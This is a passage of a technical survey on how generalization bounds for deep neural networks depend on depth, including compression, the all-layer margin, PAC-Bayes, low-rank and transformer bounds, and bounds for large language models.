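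apart from a confidence term and a factor for the loss's Lipschitz constant, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The same bound holds for the continuous limit, if the weights change continuously and their rate of change has a limited mean square. Earlier work by Hanson and Raginsky reached the rate $1/\sqrt n$ only for the continuous model.

The exponential factor now depends on $T$ and the weights rather than $L$. With $T=1$, it is about 3,000 for $M=2$ and 66 million for $M=3$. Ordinary residual networks don't scale their branches by $1/L$, so $T=L$ and the factor becomes $e^{2LM^2}$. The new bound therefore avoids exponential growth with depth only for networks in which each layer contributes less as the number of layers grows.

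The table shows how each bound grows with $L$ at fixed width and kernel size, omitting constants and logarithms. The entry for Galanti and colleagues also assumes balanced pixels and non-overlapping patches, and the entry for Marion assumes a fixed $K$.

| Bound | Norm set to 1 or 2 | Growth at 1 | Growth at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, unbounded loss | Spectral, each layer | $\sqrt L$ | up to $2^LL$ |
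| Li and colleagues, bounded loss | Spectral, each layer | $\sqrt L$ | $L$ |
| Lin and Zhang | Spectral, operator matrix | $L^{3/4}$ | $2^{L/4}L^{3/4}$ |
| Ledent and colleagues | Spectral, operator matrix | $L^{3/2}$ | $2^LL^{3/2}$ |
| Galanti and colleagues | Frobenius, kernel | $\sqrt L$ | $2^L\sqrt L$ |
| Li and colleagues, residual, bounded loss | Spectral, branch | $L$ | $L$ |
| Marion, residual | $M$, before scaling by $1/L$ | none | none |
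| Huang and colleagues, residual | $M$, before scaling by $T/L$ | none | none |

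## Can quantities measured on the training data replace the product of norms?

Trained networks usually amplify small changes to real inputs far less than the product of spectral norms, which allows for the worst possible input. One can measure this amplification on the training data from the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs and the norms of the Jacobians between layers. These measurements cannot replace the norm product in a bound on their own, because training fitted the weights to these inputs and the network could be unstable on others. A proof must also show that the stability carries over to new inputs, or else give its guarantee for a modified network.

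### Compressing a network that resists noise

Arora and colleagues, in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, bound the error of a compressed copy. Suppose a simpler network $g$ gives nearly the same scores as the trained network $f$ on the training inputs, and $q$ numbers with $r$ possible values each are enough to describe it. There are only $r^q$ such networks, so the bound for finite classes gives

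$$R(g)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\right).$$

How far a network can be simplified depends on how it responds to noise. Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a trained VGG-19. The noise was 10% as long as the input, and the relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above. A layer reduces the relative error if it stretches the signal more than it stretches a typical random vector. For example, at width 100, a rank-1 matrix aligned with the signal can preserve the signal's full length but only about a tenth of the length of random noise, while the identity matrix preserves both in full.

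The layer cushion $\mu_i$ measures this property. It is the largest number such that

$$\|A_iv\|\;\ge\;\mu_i\,\|A_i\|_F\,\|v\|$$

for every vector $v$ that reaches layer $i$ from a training input. It equals 1 for the rank-1 matrix and 0.1 for the identity. The interlayer cushion $\mu_{i\to}$ is the corresponding number for the Jacobians from layer $i$ to the layers above, and it is at most $1/\sqrt h$ in a layer of width $h$.

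To compress a layer, one fixes a set of random matrices with entries $\pm1$ before seeing the data. For each of them, one multiplies its entries by those of $A_i$ and stores only the sum. Averaging the random matrices, each multiplied by its stored number, gives an approximation of $A_i$ whose error behaves like Gaussian noise, which the higher layers then reduce. For a fully connected network, the compressed copy $\tilde f$ satisfies

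$$R(\tilde f)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{c\,L\,\max_x\|f(x)\|}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L\frac1{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right),$$

where $c$ limits how much the ReLUs shorten a signal and the maximum runs over the training inputs. The length of the actual outputs has replaced the norm product. If the cushions, $c$ and the ratio of output length to margin stay constant as layers are added, the bound grows as $L^{3/2}$, like the 2017 bounds at norm 1. The theorem also assumes that the network responds almost linearly to the compression error, and this condition becomes stricter in proportion to $L$.

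For the convolutional VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a version of the theorem gives the following effective numbers of parameters, leaving out depth, constants and logarithms:

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 645,000 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3.5 million |
| 9 | 1.2 million | 36,900 |
| 12 | 2.4 million | 22,700 |
| 15 | 2.4 million | 26,600 |
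| 18 | 262,144 | 5,050 |

The later layers shrink to between 1% and 3% of their size, while layers 4 and 6 would need more parameters than they have. The seven layers together need about 4.2 million parameters. This is far below the $10^{15}$ of the best earlier norm-based bound, but the result is still vacuous with 50,000 training images. The cushions seem to be related to generalization, since an AlexNet trained on true labels had larger layer cushions than one trained on random labels.

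The main weakness is that the guarantee covers only the compressed copy. The original and compressed networks agree on the training inputs, but the theorem does not show that they agree on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended these bounds to the original network. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) also uses compression to bound the original network's error.

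### Carrying stability over to new inputs

Nagarajan and Kolter keep the original network and prove that its stability extends to new data. On the training data, the hidden layers' outputs and the Jacobians between layers must have small norms, and no pre-activation (the number that enters a ReLU) can be close to zero. The proof extends these conditions to new inputs one layer at a time. If the lower layers meet them on some input, random noise in the weights barely changes the corresponding quantities in the next layer. A PAC-Bayes bound on those quantities in the noisy network therefore applies to the original network too.

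With $A_i^0$ for the initial weights, the result is

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L\|A_i-A_i^0\|_F^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise per weight that the network tolerates. Up to logarithms, $1/\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt h$ times the largest of five terms, each of which adds up measured Jacobian norms and output lengths over the layers. The $L$ in front comes from the number of conditions to extend. If the measured quantities stay constant and every layer moves equally far, the sum over layers in $1/\sigma$ contributes another $L$ and the distance contributes $\sqrt L$, so the bound grows as $L^{5/2}$. In practice the Jacobian terms are not constant, as their growth of 1.57 per layer showed.

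The condition on pre-activations makes the bound very large. It keeps the network linear around each training input by ensuring that noise does not switch any ReLU on or off, which puts the smallest pre-activation in a denominator. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units produces 500 million pre-activations on 50,000 examples, and some of them will almost certainly be tiny. In networks of width 40, leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations still gave a term of about 10,000. Leaving out half the units in each layer reduced it to about 100, but neither omission gives a valid bound. The full bound was orders of magnitude larger than the 2017 bounds at moderate depths and became smaller only in the deepest networks, which had 28 layers.

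### Building the measurements into the loss

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid the condition on pre-activations by changing the loss. Let $z_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$, $J_{ij}(x)$ the Jacobian from layer $i$ to layer $j$, and $\ell$ a loss between 0 and 1. The augmented loss is

$$\tilde\ell(x)=1-\big(1-\ell(x)\big)\prod_i I_{s_i}\big(\|z_i(x)\|\big)\prod_{i\le j}I_{\kappa_{ij}}\big(\|J_{ij}(x)\|\big).$$

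The function $I_s$ equals 1 up to the limit $s$ and falls linearly to 0 at $2s$. If the limits are set to the largest values on the training data, every factor equals 1 on that data and the training loss stays the same. The augmented loss rises towards 1 on a new input that the network amplifies too strongly. It is never below the original loss, so an upper bound on the augmented loss also bounds the original loss.

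The augmented loss is flat wherever the network is very unstable, which limits its Lipschitz constant everywhere. A covering argument like that of Bartlett and colleagues can then use measured Jacobians instead of the product of norms. But the new factors also depend on the hidden layers and could change abruptly. Limiting the Jacobians between all pairs of layers prevents this if the activation function's slope changes gradually. The ReLU does not meet this condition because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

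In a simplified form of the theorem, $t$ is the largest length of any training input or hidden layer output, and $J$ is the largest norm of any Jacobian between layers. Both must be at least 1. Let $b_i$ be the sum of the row lengths of $A_i$ and $a_i$ the sum of its absolute entries. If a network classifies every training example correctly with margin at least $\gamma$, its expected error is at most, up to logarithms and a confidence term,

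$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\left[\Big(\frac J\gamma+L^3J^2\Big)\,t\,\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^Lb_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+L^2J\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^La_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\right].$$

If the measured quantities and each layer's weight norms are held constant, the simplified bound grows as $L^{9/2}$, which can be larger than the exponential it replaces. For example, if every layer has spectral norm 2, then $J$ is at least 2. With $B=\gamma=1$ and constants left out, the simplified bound is then larger than the 2017 covering bound for networks with 14 or fewer layers, and possibly for deeper ones. The full theorem is tighter because it uses each Jacobian norm separately.

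The bound also depends on the largest values in the training set, so a single unusual example can make it much larger. The measured quantities still appear relevant to generalization. Wei and Ma trained a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large Jacobians, which lowered the test error from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 5.98% to 5.46% with augmentation and a low learning rate.

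### The all-layer margin

The proof becomes much shorter with a different definition of the margin, which Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, call the all-layer margin. The all-layer margin allows small changes in every layer at once, not only in the final scores. If the network applies the layers $f_1,\dots,f_L$ in turn, add a vector $\delta_i$ to the output of each layer, scaled by the length of the layer's input:

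$$z_1=f_1(x)+\delta_1\|x\|,\qquad z_i=f_i(z_{i-1})+\delta_i\|z_{i-1}\|.$$

The all-layer margin $m_f(x)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ that makes the network misclassify $x$. It is zero if the network already gets $x$ wrong.

Now compare $f$ with a network $\hat f$ that has slightly different layers. Take the smallest changes $\delta_i$ that fool $f$, and add to each one the vector

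$$\frac{f_i(z_{i-1})-\hat f_i(z_{i-1})}{\|z_{i-1}\|}.$$

These additions exactly cancel the differences between the two networks. The hidden vectors of $\hat f$ become those of the disturbed $f$, and $\hat f$ makes the same mistake. The argument also works with the networks exchanged, so

$$|m_f(x)-m_{\hat f}(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L\|f_i-\hat f_i\|^2},$$

where $\|f_i-\hat f_i\|$ is the largest difference between the two layers' outputs relative to the length of their input. In the 2017 proofs, an error in one layer had to pass through all the layers above it, and this produced the norm product. Here the error stays in its own layer, so covers for the individual layers combine without any multiplication by norms.

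Let $C_i^2/u^2$ be the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover layer $i$ to within $u$. For networks with zero training error, the expected error is then at most, up to logarithms and a smaller term,

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^LC_i}{\sqrt n}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\frac1{m_f(x_k)^2}}.$$

The sum of the $C_i$ grows linearly with depth if all layers are alike, but the all-layer margin can shrink as depth increases. In a stack of $L$ identity layers without ReLUs, a total shift of $\gamma$ requires a change of only $\gamma/L$ from each layer. The combined size of these changes is $\gamma/\sqrt L$, so the bound grows as $L^{3/2}$ overall. The bound uses an average over the training examples rather than the worst one, and a version for ReLU networks requires no condition on pre-activations.

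The all-layer margin is hard to compute. A numerical search may find changes that make the network misclassify an example, but this gives only an upper limit on the margin, and the bound requires a lower limit. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma derive a lower limit from Jacobians and output lengths. Their limit includes a correction that sums over triples of layers, which can bring the growth with depth back to $L^{9/2}$.

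They also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins. This lowered the validation error of a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when a fifth of the training labels were random. These are the best values from single training runs, so they are better evidence for using the margin as a training target than for the bound itself.

### Optimizing the bound itself

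Dziugaite and Roy obtained useful numerical guarantees with a method that gives no formula in terms of $L$. They started from a network trained by stochastic gradient descent and gave each weight its own amount of Gaussian noise. They then minimized a PAC-Bayes bound by adjusting the weights and the noise levels with gradient descent. The procedure searches for a large region of weights around the trained network in which the average training error stays low.

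On a two-class version of MNIST, the resulting bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22% across several architectures. The bounds are not vacuous, since random guessing is wrong half the time, but they are much looser than the upper bound of about 3% computed from held-out data. Depth affects the bounds only through the KL divergence. Extra layers add weights that contribute to the divergence, and the added depth can reduce the amount of noise the network tolerates. The optimization finds this tolerance numerically, so the bounds don't rely on a worst-case estimate at every layer. They apply to a stochastic network, which draws new random weights for every prediction.

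Compression gives a similar guarantee for a network with fixed weights. If a code of $\ell$ bits describes the network, and no codeword is the beginning of another, the finite-class bound holds with $\ell\ln2$ in place of $\ln|F|$. Adding layers increases the complexity term only if it makes the code longer.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that a tight bound for a compressed or randomized model may give little information about the original, because the relationship between the two models is generally uncontrolled. But their own bound for unmodified networks can't hold as generally as they state it. The amount it adds to the training error depends on how the data are distributed over regions of the input space but not on the network, so it would give the same small gap between training and test error for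 a network that had memorized random labels.

### Bounds for large language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The tokens in a document are not independent, but treating whole documents as the examples leaves hundreds of times more parameters than examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) states that a non-vacuous bound over documents requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which ruins its performance.

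Finzi and colleagues instead count tokens as examples. They store each weight in $b$ bits and mix the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing, which keeps the loss from becoming arbitrarily large. For $n$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the expected loss of this modified model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

$$c\ln V+v\sqrt c+\sqrt{2c}+q,\qquad c\approx\frac Wn\,b\ln2,$$

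where $v$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens and $q$ is the loss added by rounding the weights. In a typical example, $b$ is 3, $V$ is 50,000 and there are 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. The bound on the gap is then about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The training loss is about 2 nats and guessing gives about 11, so the bound is well below the vacuous level.

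Depth affects this bound mainly through $W$. At fixed width and a fixed amount of data, the largest term, $c\ln V$, grows linearly with $L$, and $\sqrt{2c}$ grows as $\sqrt L$. If the training data grow in proportion to $W$, $c$ does not change with depth. The guarantee covers only fresh next tokens after the contexts in the training data, not entirely new documents.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removes the parameter count by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of training data from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one batch so that the selected batch is distributed like the teacher's own output, and the student trains on it. The code records only the selections, each of which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's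 distributions over batches. Anyone with the seed, the student's starting point and the training procedure can use the selections to reproduce the trained student exactly.

At 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about one bit per weight, and less in larger models. For the same loss, larger models had shorter codes in total. In the example above, one bit per weight would lower the bound on the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Depth affects the bound only through how closely the student follows the teacher during training. The bound applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from the real data.

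*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss using the number of active features inside a model instead of its number of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.8 bits per token, slightly below the 15.6 bits of random guessing, while the measured loss is 7.4. When the calibration set shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000, the bound rises to 20.1 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss of random guessing. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound is 13.6 bits with the larger calibration set and 15.4 with the smaller one, both below the 18.0 bits of random guessing.

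Non-vacuous bounds also exist for later stages of development, such as reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). If one keeps a trained model fixed and optimizes only its prompt on new data, the model's depth does not affect the complexity term. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has $\ln|F|\approx216$, which adds about 0.33 to the bound on the error rate with 1,000 examples but more than 1 with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, under which a likely prompt counts as simpler than an unlikely one. If the prior gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 1/20, the complexity would fall from 216 to 60, and the added term with 100 examples would fall to about 0.55.

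## Does low rank in trained weights weaken the dependence on depth?

An $h$ by $h$ matrix of rank $r$ takes about $2hr$ numbers to describe instead of $h^2$. If training produces matrices close to low rank, a bound can use a smaller parameter count and rely less on the norms whose product grows exponentially with depth.

### Why weight decay favours low rank

The clearest case is a linear network, which has no ReLUs and therefore computes a single matrix $A=B_L\cdots B_1$. Among all the ways to produce a given $A$, weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, start from a known identity for that sum. If the layers are wide enough and $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $A$, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, then

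$$\min_{B_L\cdots B_1=A}\;\sum_{i=1}^L\|B_i\|_F^2=L\sum_k\sigma_k^{2/L}.$$

The total squared Frobenius norm needed to stretch a direction by $\sigma$ is smallest when every layer stretches it by $\sigma^{1/L}$, which adds $\sigma^{2/L}$ per layer. The sum on the right is the Schatten $p$ quasi-norm of $A$, raised to the power $p$, with $p=2/L$. As $L$ grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value, so the sum approaches the rank of $A$.

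A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 and one with singular values 5 and 0 both have Frobenius norm 5, so weight decay penalizes them equally in a single layer. If each matrix is instead a product of two layers, the smallest possible penalties (sums of squared weights) are 14 and 10. With ten layers, they are 25.7 and 13.8. In a very deep network, a second nonzero singular value almost doubles the penalty.

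The identity does not cover networks with ReLUs. For these networks, Ledent and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, the rank of the hidden layers' outputs approaches the smallest dimension that can represent the training data. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, also point to neural collapse, in which the upper layers map all examples of a class to nearly the same point and the rank in those layers falls to one less than the number of classes.

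Much of this evidence concerns the outputs of layers rather than their weights. If a layer's inputs lie in an $r$-dimensional space, some matrix of rank $r$ gives the same outputs for those inputs, but the trained matrix can still have a higher rank. The bounds below need the weight matrices to be close to low rank.

### Splitting a matrix at a threshold

A 100 by 100 matrix with five singular values of 1 and 95 of 0.01 has rank 100, but it acts almost entirely along five directions. Ledent and colleagues make use of this by adapting parametric interpolation, a technique Ledent and Alves had developed for filling in missing matrix entries.

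Choose a threshold $\tau$ and split the matrix into a part with the singular values above $\tau$ and a part with the rest. Let $S=\sum_k\sigma_k^p$. Every singular value above $\tau$ contributes more than $\tau^p$ to $S$, so there are at most $S/\tau^p$ of them. The large part therefore has low rank, and a grid over roughly $2hS/\tau^p$ numbers covers it. The small part has a squared Frobenius norm of at most $h\tau^2$, so a norm-based cover works well. For inputs of length at most 1 and a permitted error $u$, the logarithm of the combined covering number is, up to constants and logarithms,

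$$\frac{hS}{\tau^p}+\frac{h\tau^2}{u^2}.$$

A higher threshold leaves fewer parameters to count but a larger remainder. The two terms are equal at $\tau=(Su^2)^{1/(p+2)}$, which gives

$$\ln N(u)\;\lesssim\;h\,S^{2/(p+2)}\Big(\frac1u\Big)^{2p/(p+2)}.$$

In the example, with $\tau=u=0.1$, the large part takes $5\times200=1{,}000$ numbers. The remainder has a squared Frobenius norm of 0.0095 and adds only about 1 to this total. A grid over the whole matrix would need 10,000 numbers.

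At $p=0$, $S$ is the rank and $u$ appears only in a logarithm, as in parameter counting. At $p=2$, the formula becomes $h\|A\|_F/u$, the geometric mean of the parameter count $h^2$ and the norm-based quantity $\|A\|_F^2/u^2$. Even at $p=2$, the bound still depends partly on size, which Ledent and colleagues describe as a slight bias towards parameter counting.

### What happens to the norm product

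As in the 2017 covering proof, the error that layer $i$ may make, relative to the length of its input, is inversely proportional to the product of the other layers' spectral norms. Since $1/u$ has the exponent $2p/(p+2)$ in the covering number, the norm product gets the same exponent. If all layers use the same $p$, the main term of Ledent and colleagues' bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

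$$(L\lambda)^{\frac p{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(B\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}r_i^{\frac2{p+2}}\,h^{1+\frac p{p+2}}},\qquad r_i=\sum_k\Big(\frac{\sigma_k(A_i)}{s_i}\Big)^p.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, $s_i$ is the spectral norm of $A_i$, and $r_i$ is a soft version of the rank of $A_i$. The bound also adds a term of order $\sqrt{L^3/n}$, which a simpler proof avoids when $p=0$.

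Taking the square root halves the exponent of the norm product to $p/(p+2)$. For ten layers, each with spectral norm 3, the norm product is 59,049, and it contributes a factor of 243 at $p=2$, about 39 at $p=1$ and 1 at $p=0$.

At $p=0$ the bound is of order $L\sqrt{hr/n}$ for matrices of rank $r$, so it requires on the order of $hrL^2$ examples. A bound based on the total number of parameters requires on the order of $h^2L^2$. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, these are 1 million and 100 million examples, so low rank makes the bound ten times smaller for a given $n$. Doubling the depth quadruples both numbers, so the bound still grows linearly in $L$. It would grow more slowly only if deeper networks had matrices of lower rank. One factor of $L$ in $L^2$ comes from the number of layers and the other from the logarithm of the norm product, much as in Long and Sedghi's bound.

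The theorem holds for all $p$ between 0 and 2 at once, so one can choose $p$ for each layer after training. The best choice depends on the norms. In a ten-layer network of matrices like the one in the example, with $B=\lambda=1$, each layer contributes 10,000 to the sum at $p=0$ and about 5,400 at $p=1/2$, including the factor for $L\lambda$. Doubling all the weights leaves the contribution at $p=0$ unchanged but raises the one at $p=1/2$ to about 86,000, because the norm product becomes 1,024. Approximate low rank therefore helps most when the spectral norms are close to 1.

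For convolutional layers, the theorem counts each kernel weight once. A layer with 3-by-3 kernels and 64 input and output channels has 36,864 weights, but at rank 10 it contributes 6,400 parameters. Another version uses loss augmentation to replace the norms of the lower layers with measured output lengths. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large networks unless one optimizes them aggressively. They also note that small networks and layers don't always have low rank.

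### A constant raised to the power L

Pinto and colleagues had earlier tried to use low rank without covering numbers. Ordinary peeling can't do this because, for given random signs, it depends only on how far a matrix of limited spectral norm can stretch one particular vector, and a rank-1 matrix can stretch that vector as far as a matrix of higher rank can. Pinto and colleagues therefore give each output coordinate its own random numbers and add the layers one at a time with a chain rule by Andreas Maurer.

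Each new layer multiplies the complexity of the layers below by its spectral norm and a universal constant $C_1$. It also adds a term that depends on how far apart the outputs of two networks in the class can be. That distance involves only the smallest rank among the layers so far, so the ranks don't multiply. The resulting complexity bound is of order

$$C_1^L\,B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)\,Lr\sqrt{\frac hn}.$$

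The Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank $r$ can be $\sqrt r$ times its spectral norm, so the bound of Golowich and colleagues can contain a factor of $r^{L/2}$ for the same networks. Pinto and colleagues remove that factor but introduce $C_1^L$, where $C_1$ is at least 11 according to Ledent and colleagues. Since $11^L$ exceeds $r^{L/2}$ for every rank below 121, this change makes the bound worse for the low-rank networks it was meant for. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that $C_1^L$ comes only from the proof, like the $2^L$ in the 2015 bound. Without it, their bound would improve on the 2017 bounds when the rank is smaller than the number of layers, but it would still contain the full product of spectral norms.

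They also note that neural collapse with two classes would produce layers of rank 1. Golowich and colleagues' argument for such layers implies that the layers above the first rank-1 layer affect the bound only through their combined Lipschitz constant and a factor of $(\ln n)^{3/2}$, which is about 36 for 50,000 examples. The argument requires a rank of exactly 1, because the upper layers can amplify any component that remains in other directions.

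### Norm-based bounds for transformers

A transformer represents each of the $T$ tokens in a text by a vector with $h$ coordinates. In every layer, an attention step mixes the vectors of different tokens and a feedforward step then processes each vector separately. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, a simplified attention step computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(XW_{QK}X^\top\big)\,XW_V.$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every token receives a weighted average. The feedforward step multiplies by a third matrix, $W_M$, and a normalization step keeps every token vector at length 1 or less.

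Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved a norm-based bound for such networks that grows only logarithmically with $T$. With $a$ as a limit on the matrices' (2,1) norms, its leading term has the form

$$\frac{a\,C^LL^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The $L^{3/2}$ again comes from dividing the permitted error among the layers, and $C$ is the largest factor by which one layer can enlarge an error. For ReLU networks, $C=s_Ms_V(1+4s_{QK})$, where each $s$ is the spectral norm of the matrix in its subscript. The 1 accounts for the error in the vectors that attention averages, and $4s_{QK}$ accounts for the change in the attention weights. The coefficient is 4 because both vectors in each score carry the error and the softmax can double the resulting change. Spectral norms of 1 prevent exponential growth in fully connected networks,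 but here they still allow it because they give $C=5$, and $5^{12}$ is about 244 million.

In *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Trauger and Tewari (2023) removed the dependence on the sequence length $T$. They approximate the weight matrix itself, so the approximation works for any number of tokens. In exchange, their bound uses the (1,1) norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. For an orthogonal matrix of width 768 with entries of equal size, this norm is about 21,000, compared with 768 for the (2,1) norm. The depth factor is still $C^LL^{3/2}$.

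### Choosing p after training

In *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, Sakai and Imaizumi apply parametric interpolation to all three matrices in every layer, with a separate $p$ for each matrix. A matrix with $S=\sum_k\sigma_k^p$ adds to the bound, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\;S^{\frac1{p+2}}\;C^{\frac{Lp}{p+2}}\;L^{\frac p{p+2}}\;h^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}}.$$

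For 12 layers, $C=2$ and width 768, the factors other than $S^{1/(p+2)}$ are:

| $p$ | $C^{Lp/(p+2)}$ | $L^{p/(p+2)}$ | $h^{(p+1)/(p+2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.3 | 84 |
| 2 | 64 | 3.5 | 146 |

The older bounds contain the factor $C^L=4{,}096$. A larger $p$ tightens the bound only if $S^{1/(p+2)}$ falls enough to offset the other factors, which requires many small singular values. If all singular values are 1, then $S=h$ for every $p$. The first and last factors of the formula then multiply to $h$, and raising $p$ only increases depth's contribution to the bound.

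The proof allows the choice to be made after training by making the guarantee hold for every value in a grid at once. This adds a term of order $\sqrt{L\ln(L+\ln h)/n}$, which is about 0.03 for these values of $L$ and $h$ and $n = 50{,}000$ examples.

If all matrices have rank $r$ and use $p=0$, a sharper version of the bound grows as $\sqrt{Lhr/n}$, ignoring logarithms. But the grid for the low-rank part has to be finer by a factor of up to $C^L$, whose logarithm is $L\ln C$. Including this logarithm makes the growth linear in $L$ again, as in the bound for fully connected networks.

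Sakai and Imaizumi used BERT Miniatures, 24 published language models with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768, to compare the leading factor in their bound with the one in Edelman and colleagues' bound. Their own factor grew more slowly, both with depth at fixed width and with width at fixed depth. The best choice of $p$ was 0 for every matrix in every model.

This is weak evidence that training lowers the rank. The attention matrices have rank at most 64 because each attention head in these models works with 64 coordinates, while the singular values of the feedforward matrices decline slowly. At $p=0$ the factor depends on the weights only through their ranks. If those ranks are as high as the architecture allows, random weights would give the same value, and going from 2 to 12 layers multiplies the factor by six.

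The theory also covers a simpler architecture than BERT's, one with a single attention head per layer and no residual connections, so Sakai and Imaizumi don't treat the computed values as bounds for BERT. The values are very large even as a rough guide. For the model with 12 layers and width 768, the formula gives about $82{,}000/\sqrt n$ at full rank, which falls below 1 only with about 7 billion examples.

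### Counting the parameters of a transformer

Parameter-counting bounds avoid $C^L$ without any assumption about norms or rank. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a transformer with $W$ parameters lies between constant multiples of

$$LW\ln(TW/L)\quad\text{and}\quad LW\ln(TW).$$

At fixed width, $W$ is proportional to $L$, so the bound on the gap is again linear in depth, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers hard attention, in which each token attends only to the positions with the highest score. A transformer with softmax attention can imitate sigmoid units, and the known bounds on the VC dimension of networks with such units are much worse.

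For the upper bound, Yang and colleagues extend the sign-counting argument for ReLU networks by adding a polynomial for every comparison between two attention scores. The number of comparisons grows as $T^3$, but this affects only the logarithm in the bound. For the lower bound, they build a network in which one attention step selects one of $T$ positions and so retrieves about $\log_2T$ stored labels. Repeating this step in every layer gives the bound its factor of $L$.

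The extra factor of $L$ disappears if the computer rounds all weights and intermediate results to a fixed finite set of numbers. The class of networks is then finite, and the logarithm of its size is proportional to $W$. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows that, with this rounding, a transformer that fits all its training data needs on the order of $Lh^2/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, apart from a smaller term for the vocabulary. This number grows linearly with depth, whereas the VC dimension gives quadratic growth.

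They also study a learner that draws weights at random until the network fits the data. If a transformer of smaller width $h_t$ and depth $L_t$ can compute the target, the $Lh^2$ term becomes roughly $hh_t(L+L_t)+L_th_t^2$. With $h=768$ and $h_t=64$, the coefficient of $L$ falls by a factor of 12. This happens because a small network fits inside a large one in many equivalent ways, so random draws find simple solutions more often. The dependence on $L$ remains linear, as it does for low-rank matrices.

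## What depth dependence follows from analysing gradient descent itself?

Norm-based and parameter-counting bounds hold for every network within some limit on its norms or parameter count, whether or not training would produce it. Another approach bounds only the networks that gradient descent reaches from a random start. This helps with depth, because independent random matrices rarely align in the way that would make the norm of their product as large as the product of their norms. But the existing proofs require extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training.

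### A wide network is nearly linear in its weights

Let $w$ be all the weights together, $w_0$ their random starting values, and $\nabla f_{w_0}(x)$ the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Close to the start,

$$f_w(x)\;\approx\;f_{w_0}(x)+\nabla f_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so training resembles fitting a linear predictor to the fixed features $\nabla f_{w_0}(x)$. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and co-workers introduced in 2018, is the inner product of these features for two inputs. As the width goes to infinity, gradient descent on the network follows the same path as on the linear predictor.

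Width matters because a wide network can change its output through small changes to many weights. Suppose the matrices start with standard Gaussian entries and each layer's output is multiplied by $\sqrt{2/h}$, which gives the same network as the common ReLU initialization. An $h$ by $h$ matrix then has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt h$, but the distance $\rho$ that the weights must move need not grow with $h$. At width 10,000 and $\rho=10$, no matrix changes by more than about 5% of its norm.

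A linear predictor's complexity is at most its weight norm times the length of its inputs, divided by $\sqrt n$. For the linearized network, the distance the weights move replaces the weight norm, and the length of the gradient replaces the input length, so the bound contains no product of norms.

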